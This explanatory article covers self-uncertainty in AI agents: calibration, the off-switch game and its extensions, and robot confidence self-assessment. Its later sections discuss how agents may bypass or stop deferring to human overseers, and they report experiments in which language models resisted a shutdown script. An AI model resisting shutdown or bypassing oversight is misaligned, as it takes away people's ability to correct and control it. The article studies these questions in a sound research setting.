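# Self-Uncertainty and Shared Self-Models in Artificial Agents

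## What an agent can be unsure of in itself, and what it can share

Self-uncertainty, in robotics and artificial intelligence, is an agent's doubt about itself rather than about the world around it. An agent here is any machine or program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that writes and runs code. Some engineers want to build in such doubt so that a machine asks for help or hands over control when a more confident one would carry on and make mistakes. Others propose giving machines human-like limits of speed, memory or skill. Related research concerns whether several agents should share one description of themselves, or appear to people as one individual. Both lines of research bear on how much people trust machines and whether that trust is deserved.

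Suppose a user tells a household robot to clear the table after dinner, and the table holds plates, a wet wine glass, a candle and an unfinished jigsaw. The robot can be unsure what its user wants. "Clear" covers the plates and probably not the jigsaw, but only the user knows for certain, so examining the jigsaw more closely won't settle the question. The robot can be unsure of its ability, because its gripper has lifted a thousand dry tumblers but never a wet glass with a thin stem. It can be unsure of its own reasoning if it has concluded that the candle is cold because it shows no flame, which doesn't follow. And if the household owns two robots of the same make, it can be unsure which one it is. A camera over the table shows two identical arms, and only one moves when this robot sends a command to its motors.

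Each kind of doubt needs a different remedy. Asking the user settles what to do about the jigsaw, but not whether the robot can lift the wine glass safely. For that, the robot needs a careful trial lift or a record of earlier ones. To catch a bad inference, it needs to recheck the steps. A robot that is rightly sure of its grip but never doubts its instructions will take the jigsaw apart without dropping a piece, even if the user wanted it left intact.

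Doubt about ability and doubt about reasoning are easy to confuse in language models because both are reported as a percentage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) distinguish a model's reported confidence before a task that it can succeed from its reported confidence afterwards that its work was right. On long programming tasks, they asked for a new estimate after every step and expected the estimates to improve, but all the Claude Sonnet models they tested grew more overconfident as they worked. Even the estimate made after a task does not quite measure confidence in the reasoning, because a faulty argument can still lead to a correct answer.

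When two identical robots work in the same room, each can be unsure which one it is. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, gave a humanoid its own joint readings and the outlines of the bodies in a camera picture, without labeling which body was its own. The joint readings match one body in the current picture but usually none in a picture from another moment. The system learned to pick out its own body by training on that difference alone. In a simulated scene with two identical humanoids, it chose correctly 99.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, general-purpose models given the same scene and joint angles, were right about 60% of the time; chance would give 50%.

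### What a self-model is

A self-model is an agent's internal description of its own body, abilities, state or goals, which it uses to predict outcomes and choose actions. The 2022 paper *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* uses a narrower engineering definition, in which self-modelling means learning a predictive model of one's own dynamics. The robot uses the model to predict where its arm would end up after each of several candidate movements, and compares them before it moves. The advantage of self-modelling over learning the task directly correlated strongly and positively with the complexity of the robot's body, measured by its number of independently movable joints (R² = 0.90).

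Ordinary industrial arms have self-models too. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) points out that the manufacturer ships the arm with a fixed model of its geometry inside the controller. That model doesn't represent uncertainty. If a joint wears or bends, the controller keeps computing positions from the old geometry, so a robot can have a self-model without self-uncertainty. A learned model can at least help a robot detect the mismatch. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) report a learned model that is accurate to about one percent of the robot's workspace and can also help the robot detect and locate damage.

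The humanoid that learned to find itself among others went on to learn a model of this sort. Given a set of joint angles and a point in space, the model returns the probability that the point lies inside the robot's body. It can also be run in reverse to find the joint angles that would bring the hand to a chosen point, and the real robot reached a small lamp this way in 44 of 50 trials. The researchers then deliberately swapped "self" and "other" in some of the training outlines, which made the robot learn a less accurate model of its body. The overlap between the predicted and actual body, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.90 with every outline labeled correctly to 0.11 with half labeled correctly.

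A self-model can represent an agent's internal parts rather than its body. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a neural network intervenes on its own internal parts, observes how its functioning changes, and learns to predict the effects of interventions it has not tried.

None of this presupposes consciousness, since a robot can predict where its elbow will be without experiencing having an elbow. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, describe the self in robots as a network of predictive models, some for the position of the limbs, others for memories or intentions. They concentrate on the self in thought and action and set aside the question of felt experience, though they hope robotics will eventually help with that too.

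### Whether a machine can be uncertain

A printed weather forecast contains the words "70% chance of rain" and is not unsure of anything. Perhaps a robot's doubts are of the same kind, information about uncertainty with nobody uncertain. The philosopher Luis Rosa takes up the problem, again without requiring a conscious mind. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, separates epistemic uncertainty, where the available information leaves a question open, from subjective uncertainty, where the system's own stance leaves it open. In people the two come apart in both directions. Someone may be certain that aliens exist on evidence that settles nothing, or doubt that he could learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that he could. (Many machine-learning papers use "epistemic" for gaps in what a model has learned, which is closer to Rosa's "subjective".)

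He judges whether a system is uncertain by how its stored doubt affects what it does. A system that holds a statement to be 90% probable should, when asked about its opposite, return 10%, not 100%. The test is harder to apply when one part of a machine overrules another. Suppose the robot's vision network gives an 85% probability that the wine glass is empty, but the control program treats anything above 80% as true. The robot then tips the glass into the dishwasher without pausing, and it is unclear whether the robot was uncertain.

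One answer is that the robot was uncertain and ignored its own doubt. Rosa prefers to say that it was not uncertain, because nothing in its conduct or further processing showed hesitation. He argues that the first answer needs a rule for when a part's uncertainty counts as the whole machine's, and that such a rule is hard to state when one part is sure, another is not, and the program favours the sure one. His own answer is simpler, but he acknowledges that it means we can no longer criticise the robot for disregarding its own uncertainty. Most people would want to make exactly that criticism, and simplicity seems a modest reason for giving it up.

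The answer makes little difference to the designer. Either way, the problem is the 80% threshold, and the designer can fix it by raising the threshold or by passing the 85% figure on to whatever decides whether to pour.

Confidence is also hard to measure in language models. Researchers estimate it by asking the model for a number, by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to words. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that such models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive and distrust all three methods. For instance, agreement between answers depends on "temperature", a setting the user can change to make the choice of words more or less random. Lowering it makes the model look more confident without changing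 the model itself.

Keeling and Street also consider the engineering view that, if the purpose is to have probabilities that match the facts, any signal that provides them will do, whatever produces it. They reject this as an account of what researchers mean, because many of those researchers want honest models, and a model could produce well-matched numbers by imitating a careful person. A good track record for the robot's numbers is therefore enough for a designer to decide whether it should lift the glass, but not to claim that it truthfully reports its own state.

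There is some evidence that the system uses these numbers internally, as Rosa requires. Barkan and colleagues offered language models contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and the models accepted and declined roughly as a rational bettor with their stated probabilities would. This shows a link between the models' reports and their choices, but not the inner mental state that Keeling and Street have in mind.

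### Calibration and discrimination

The quality of a track record depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail, whatever the average probability.

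Let the robot attempt ten tasks, report 90% on each, and succeed on six. The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability for task i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the robot had said 60% every time, it would have scored 0.24. The 60% answer is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing between the wine glass and the plates because it is the same for both.

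A better forecaster might give 80% to five tasks, of which four succeed, and 40% to the other five, of which two succeed. These forecasts are still calibrated, and they also separate the tasks more likely to succeed from those less likely to. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as one half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

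| Forecast for ten tasks, six successes | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The middle columns come from a formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, in which the Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). Resolution measures how far the success rates of the differently rated groups lie from the overall rate. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies this formula to language models' ratings of tasks and finds that a model's rating of the effort involved predicts success with lower calibration error and higher resolution than its rating of its own confidence.

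A system can be bad at estimating its chances of success but fair at ranking which problems it is more likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it expected to resolve, and estimate its chances on each. Its average estimate was 62% on the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Yet its estimates ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714, and four of the nine successes were among the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more. The ranking result rests on few cases, some of them closely related, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Answering 10% every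 time would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.09, but wouldn't have helped a mathematician decide which conjectures to try first.

A robot can choose among tasks using discrimination alone, but to decide whether to attempt a single task it needs calibration, because the decision depends on how likely failure is and how bad it would be. If breaking a glass is as bad as asking the user five unnecessary questions, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failure exceeds 20%. A robot that reports a 90% chance of success but succeeds only 60% of the time will never ask. On average, it will do as much harm per glass as two unnecessary questions, twice the harm of asking every time.

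### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behavior, such as following the agent's advice or letting it act on its own. A user with a broken wrist may let the robot carry the glasses while expecting it to drop them, which is reliance with little trust. Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's help when the agent is right and rejecting it when the agent is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting good advice.

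Increasing trust is therefore a poor aim. If the robot's advice is right six times in ten, a user who trusts it completely will follow four bad suggestions, and one who distrusts it completely will reject six good ones. Persuading the second user to trust the robot completely would replace one kind of error with the other, and the user still couldn't tell good advice from bad. It would help if the robot's confidence differed between its good and bad suggestions, which is discrimination again, and if the user paid attention to the difference.

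*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this. The most common measure, the accuracy of the final decision, does not distinguish a user who judged the advice well from one who already held the same opinion. Most of the studies therefore have people decide before and after seeing the advice, so that experimenters can count how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first reject incorrect advice. High scores on trust questionnaires do not show that a user has either ability. The evidence is narrow, though, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

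### Three things called "shared"

Two robots carrying a table together have a shared self-model in the strict sense if both consult and update a description of the pair that includes their combined lifting strength and the charge in each battery. Such a model can contribute to collective awareness, a group's ability to combine its members' information about themselves and their surroundings into knowledge the group can use. Ten robots with the same factory description of their bodies do not yet have a shared self-model, because each copy describes only one robot's body, not the group.

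A shared mental model is the knowledge of the task, the team and its members that human and artificial teammates have in common. For example, a user and a robot may both know that the plates go first and that the user handles the wine glasses. An engineer cannot send the person's share of this knowledge over a network, and the person's and robot's understanding can diverge without either noticing.

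Robot identity is the "someone" people take a robot to be, marked by a name and a voice, and it may occupy one body or several. The same named assistant might speak from both a kitchen robot and a vacuum cleaner, even if the two run unconnected software. Conversely, the pair with the table may share a detailed self-model and still go by different names. A user who has watched the kitchen robot handle wine glasses carefully may expect the same care from the vacuum cleaner that shares its name, though the vacuum cleaner has no arm and no model of a wine glass.

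## An agent unsure of its goal: the off-switch game

A robot unsure whether "clear the table" includes the jigsaw could ask its user, but it needs a reason to ask rather than pack the puzzle away, and a reason to accept a no. The usual design provides neither, because it scores the agent on a fixed objective, and the agent earns no more points once somebody switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot built only to clear tables, with no instinct for self-preservation, would score higher if nobody could stop it.

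In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed making the robot uncertain about its objective. In their model, the robot tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is, and it treats her decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something bad. The robot defers to her because deferring has the higher expected value, so this formal argument for humility in machines doesn't require a modest temperament.

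### Acting, switching off or waiting

The game has one robot, one human and one proposed action, which would be worth U to the human. U is negative if the action would harm her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. The robot is certain that it can carry out the action and unsure only of the goal. It moves first, and can act at once for a payoff of U, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0. Both receive the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing by acting against her interests. The switch can stand for any kind of veto, including an order to leave the jigsaw alone.

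A rational human, in the game's sense, allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for her therefore yields the larger of U and 0 in every case, which averages E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value under the robot's beliefs. Without her, the robot has to make one choice to cover every case, and the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. The value of waiting is the difference:

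V = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

V is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. V is positive whenever the robot thinks the action has some chance of being good and some chance of being bad, since the human will then sometimes correct the choice the robot would have made alone. Being 99% sure that the action is good lowers the value of waiting but doesn't remove it.

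Suppose the robot proposes to put the unfinished jigsaw back in its box. It assigns probability 0.6 to the user wanting a bare table, which would make the action worth +10, and 0.4 to her wanting to finish the puzzle tomorrow, which would make it worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision, a rational user will approve in the first case and refuse in the second, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

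All of this depends on the link between her choice and U. If the robot believed her choice carried no information about U, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the expected values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

### When the human makes mistakes

Real users mishear questions and press the wrong button. If the user gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whichever answer is right, waiting yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 from good plans that she approves, minus 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.6 from bad plans that she approves by mistake, for a total of 3.2. The robot still does best to wait. But if its confidence that she wants a bare table rises to 0.95, acting at once yields 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, while waiting for the same user yields only 7.4 because most of her refusals would be mistakes, so the robot packs up the puzzle without asking.

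| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Wait, user never errs | Wait, user errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

Whether the robot defers thus depends on both its own doubt and the user's reliability. With a user who errs 20% of the time, this robot waits if its confidence is between about 33% and 89%. It switches itself off if its confidence is lower and acts without waiting if it is higher. At 95% confidence, it would still wait for a user who erred less than about 9.5% of the time. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, even if the user never errs.

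Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler picture of human error, in which mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived

V = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S measures how steeply the human's chance of approving the action rises with its true value, and C is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with S. The second is the loss the robot would expect if her interventions were unrelated to U. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler a working off switch.

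A robot can have too much doubt about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how useful the robot would be to a population of customers, and found that its value peaked when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified and fell when they added more uncertainty. The robot lost more value for the same incentive to wait when it had more actions to choose among. Its confidence about its goal therefore needs to be calibrated, because people will struggle to correct an overconfident robot and will get little use from an underconfident one.

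### Too many refusals, and too much obedience

The 20% error rate treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals alike. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, separated them, and allowed the robot to hold any beliefs about U, with no bell curve required. They represent a fallible human as a rational player who, with some probability, pursues the exact opposite of what is good for her. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and the human's chances of answering correctly in the good case (r₁) and in the bad case (r₂). Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and waiting is worth

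p × r₁ × G − (1 − p) × (1 − r₂) × L

For the earlier robot with 95% confidence, acting without asking is worth 8.5. If the user refuses 20% of good plans but never approves a bad one, waiting for her answer is worth only 7.6, so the robot acts. If she approves every good plan and also 20% of the bad ones, waiting is worth 9.3, so the robot asks. Needless refusals therefore lead a confident robot to bypass her, which is a problem for safety because a cautious overseer is likely to refuse too often. If she approves everything, asking is worth exactly as much as acting, so the robot has no reason to ask.

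Bypassing her can be right. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and acts on those preferences, even if that means disobeying an order. With a perfect model of what she might care about, the inferring robot can always do better. But if its model leaves out features that matter to her, it obeys less than it should. Suppose the jigsaw robot's model covers tidiness and breakages but not unfinished projects. The robot will then interpret each order to leave the puzzle alone as a mistake by someone who wants a tidy table.

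Irrelevant extra features instead make the robot more obedient, but it still does better than a blindly obedient one, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model. They also found that a robot that acts on whichever preferences best explain its orders so far should nearly always obey the first order it gets. If it is about to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should fall back on obedience.

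A simple programming error can do more damage than a missing feature. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models that includes the off-switch game. If a sign is reversed in the robot's representation of the reward, the robot need not obey a shutdown command. It can test its model by checking how well the model predicts what people do, but an error elsewhere in its understanding of the world can prevent this check from catching the mistake.

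### Whether the robot will want to learn, and what it will learn

The proof makes strong assumptions about the robot as well as the human. Waiting is valuable in the game because it lets the robot learn, and the statistician I. J. Good proved that a decision-maker never expects to do worse by getting free information before choosing. His theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to revise their probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that real AI agents will fit this description. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because it could be misleading. An agent that works with ranges of probability may also turn it down, and a designer might sensibly choose to use ranges when there is little evidence.

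One reply is that designers should avoid building such agents. Neth agrees but considers this a real drawback, because many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to be too. Avoiding those designs also wouldn't solve the whole problem. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent would have good reason to suspect that it will sometimes update incorrectly, and Good's theorem doesn't apply to an agent with that suspicion. The suspicion can therefore weaken the deference that uncertainty about its goals was supposed to produce.

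Neth's other objection is that the robot may not learn the human's real preferences. Suppose an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is perfectly reliable, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. A noisy microphone, white lies or self-deception could produce that error rate.

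Milli and colleagues' work suggests an answer, that a robot should not defer when it has good reason to expect a wrong reply. Neth agrees that this looks fine if the robot's prior, the probabilities it starts with, is reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't specify the right objective, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify. A robot with a strange prior can be confident for bad reasons and discount a refusal that should have corrected it. Neth adds that even a rare failure could be irreversible, and borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

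High stakes can also favour waiting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that a request to shut down is a credible sign that something terrible may follow, especially if people can express how strongly they object. An agent would have to be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, to ignore such a request. The jigsaw example partly supports this argument. At 95% confidence, with a user who errs 20% of the time, the robot goes back to waiting if the loss in the bad case is raised from 20 to more than 47.5. But the robot has to consider such a large loss possible. If its prior treats an orange sky as a minor blemish, the risk of one won't make it wait, so the objection about priors still holds.

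### When the robot knows something the human does not

Carey and Everitt prove in *Human Control* (2023) that a CIRL agent will shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, if four conditions hold. The agent's observations must leave it certain of the human's hidden preferences, the agent must control whether it shuts down, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know everything the human has observed. The guarantee doesn't come from the agent's doubt about the human's preferences, since the first condition rules that doubt out. The last condition will often fail because people and machines see different things.

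The original game avoids the problem by assuming that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption and gave each side private information. In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields the following:

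| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. Over the four equally likely combinations, the pair average (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then earns +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code earns 0 on version 1.0, where she refuses, and +5 on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her payoff exactly, the best policy has the assistant act without asking her half the time.

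Giving the human better information can make the assistant wait for her less often. Garber and colleagues built a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit, the assistant always waits in optimal play, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the pair sort good cases from bad ones more finely, and in this variant the best sorting requires less waiting.

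Giving the assistant less information can backfire in the same way, and so can letting it say more. In one construction, the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it is allowed one additional message. But if it can tell the human everything it has observed, always waiting is again among the best policies.

Garber and colleagues argue that this outcome can still be a problem even though the human ends up better off by her own measure, because a payoff function may not capture everything she wants. A user might well accept a few failed deletions in return for being asked every time. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Its game also lasts a single round, and asking carries no penalty.

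### Giving a trained system this doubt

In all these games the robot starts with a set of probabilities about what the human wants, and a designer has to get them from somewhere. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the robot learn them from the human's choices between options. Their human is boundedly rational, meaning that she has trouble telling apart options of nearly equal value and sometimes picks the worse one. They develop the analysis further in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Whether the robot should defer depends on both parties:

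| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if its expected payoff is high enough |

With a fallible human, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. The jigsaw robot at 95% confidence belongs in the bottom right cell, since it has some doubt and acts anyway. Deference becomes rarer if answering takes the human any effort. A robot that is certain of her utility will then never defer, even if she is rational, and an uncertain one will defer only when the expected benefit outweighs that effort.

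Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility, as a standard neural network would, but it sometimes did when it kept a probability distribution. The choice among three ways of computing that distribution made fairly little difference. A designer who wants deference should therefore avoid models that provide only a single best estimate.

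That advice is harder to follow for language models. Developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model on their choices, and use it to adjust the language model. People have to pick a winner even when they find the two answers incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person in this position will look boundedly rational to the machine, because she may choose differently when shown the same pair again. Training can therefore make people seem less reliable than they are, which reduces the machine's incentive to defer to them. The simulated robots learned from small sets of choices, and giving a language model a comparable distribution over human goals remains a separate engineering problem.

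Some language models from 2025 behaved in shutdown tests more like agents with a fixed task. In an experiment Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The original instructions may have been unclear, and the fact that the models obeyed clearer ones does not show that they were unsure of their goal.

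### Keeping the doubt from being learned away

A robot that starts out suitably unsure of someone's preferences may lose that uncertainty as it learns them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from those sources, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the agent's sources of information as well as on its calibration.

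Ordinary experience can have a similar effect without any tampering. Suppose the jigsaw robot starts out 60% confident that its user wants bare tables, and each evening's evidence, including her answers, is twice as likely if she does as if she doesn't. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 3, then 6, then 12 to 1. After the third evening the robot is 92% confident, above the 89% at which it stops waiting for a user who errs 20% of the time. It won't ask on the fourth evening, though she has watched it ask three evenings in a row and may rely on it to ask again. She loses little if the robot's model of her is sound, because its confidence is then justified, but if the model doesn't allow for unfinished projects, the same evidence can make the robot just as sure of something false.

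A designer could cap the robot's confidence at 80%. The robot would then value acting at 4 and waiting at 5.6, so it would keep asking. When the robot would otherwise have been correctly 95% sure, the cap lowers the expected value of its decision by 1.1 points, from 8.5 to 7.4. When it would have been 95% sure but the true probability was only 60%, the cap raises the expected value by 5.2 points, from −2 to 3.2. If those are the only two possibilities, the cap helps on average when more than about 17% of the robot's 95% judgements should have been 60%. To set the cap well, the designer would need to know how often the robot is overconfident about what people want.

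Like limits on a robot's capabilities, some other designs don't rely on doubt about goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that it has no motive to prevent a shutdown however much it learns about its user. Thorstad objects that such an agent would choose at random between a short run and a long one even when the long one would let it do far more good. Benavoli and colleagues would instead rank the shutdown instruction above every task, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh it. The robot would have to want shutdown when the human asks for it and not otherwise, which they note is hard to learn from preference data.

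## Robots that report their confidence before a task

The robots in the off-switch games had no uncertainty about their ability to carry out their plans. A real robot may drop the wine glass it is asked to pick up, and its user would like some idea of that risk beforehand. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a method developed largely by aerospace engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder, has a robot rate its own competence at a task and report the rating to a human supervisor, who decides whether to let it start.

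Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, explain the method with a truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network without meeting a motorcycle gang that steals the cargo. A supervisor can authorise or cancel a trip but can't steer. The truck plans with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task that lists the possible situations, the available moves, and the probability and reward of each result. The truck earns 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and loses 100 for each step. A program called a solver then searches for a policy, a rule that picks a move in every situation.

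In an earlier version of the idea, experts assigned a confidence level to each situation by hand. FaMSeC calculates the level from numbers the planning process already produces.

### The five factors

Alignment quality measures how well the truck's formal task matches what the supervisor wanted. A low rating would reveal a misunderstood instruction, as in the jigsaw problem of the previous section. The rating depends on whether the formal task includes everything she cares about and whether it ranks the possible results as she would. Engineers could test the ranking by inferring her preferences from her choices, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for detecting what the task description leaves out.

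Model quality measures how well the truck's assumptions about the roads and the gang explain its recorded trips. If the gang keeps making moves that are nearly impossible under the model, the rating drops. The truck can't do this calculation before its first delivery on a new network because it needs recorded trips.

A truck with the right goal and an accurate model can still plan badly, because it has limited time to search for a policy. Solver quality compares the truck's policy with one from a slower, more thorough "trusted" solver. The trusted solver is too slow to run on the truck, so engineers run it beforehand on sample tasks and train a neural network to predict how well it would do on a new one. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two solvers are equally good.

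In a test that compared solvers directly, those that looked six to ten moves ahead did about equally well on a map with 13 junctions. On a map with 45 junctions, solvers that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than a trusted one that looked 25 ahead. But a solver that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83 on the larger map, better than those that looked four to 19 ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers with moderate foresight hesitated in order to avoid the gang and so incurred penalties for delay.

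Outcome assessment takes the policy as given and compares its likely results with the supervisor's standard. A low rating can show that the task is too hard even for a good planner, for example because the only road to the customer passes the gang.

Experience from earlier trips, by this truck or others, can reveal dangers that the designers left out of the model. For example, if fuel becomes expensive, the gang might stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush where escape is difficult. Another company's drivers could learn this long before the truck's designers do.

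The factors are easier to interpret together. Israelsen and colleagues simulated trips on one map with a finished policy and with one that the solver had not finished. With the unfinished policy, every run ended below zero and outcome assessment gave its lowest score. The score was correct, but a supervisor who saw only that score might have blamed the roads. If she also saw the solver rating, she could give the truck more time to plan instead of cancelling the trip.

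### From simulated runs to a phrase

To assess outcomes, the truck simulates its policy many times, 1,000 or 10,000 in the published examples, and records the total reward z from each run. The supervisor sets a standard z\*, the lowest total she would accept. The truck then calculates its average surplus U and average shortfall L over all the runs:

U = average of max(z − z\*, 0)

L = average of max(z\* − z, 0)

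Score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score is 1 if every run beats the standard, 0 if the surpluses and shortfalls balance, and −1 if every run falls short. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) labels scores below −0.75 "very bad", up to −0.25 "bad", up to 0.25 "fair", up to 0.75 "good" and above that "very good".

The numbers in this example are invented. A truck simulates 100 trips, and each trip is worth +600 if the truck arrives quickly, +100 if it arrives late and −1,200 if the gang catches it.

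| Invented case | Quick | Late | Caught | Standard | U | L | Score | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 440 | 120 | 0.57 | good |
| Customer in a hurry | 70 | 20 | 10 | 300 | 210 | 190 | 0.05 | fair |
| More active gang | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 380 | 240 | 0.23 | fair |

On the ordinary day, the surplus is 0.7 × 600 + 0.2 × 100 = 440 and the shortfall is 0.1 × 1,200 = 120, so the score is 320/560. For the customer in a hurry, the truck drives as before, and its rating falls only because the standard is higher.

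The score differs from the probability of success. With the more active gang, 80% of the runs still beat the standard, but the truck reports only "fair" confidence because each capture carries such a large penalty. A version that counts runs without weighing them would give 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or "good". Israelsen and colleagues recommend that version for tasks with only two outcomes, success and failure.

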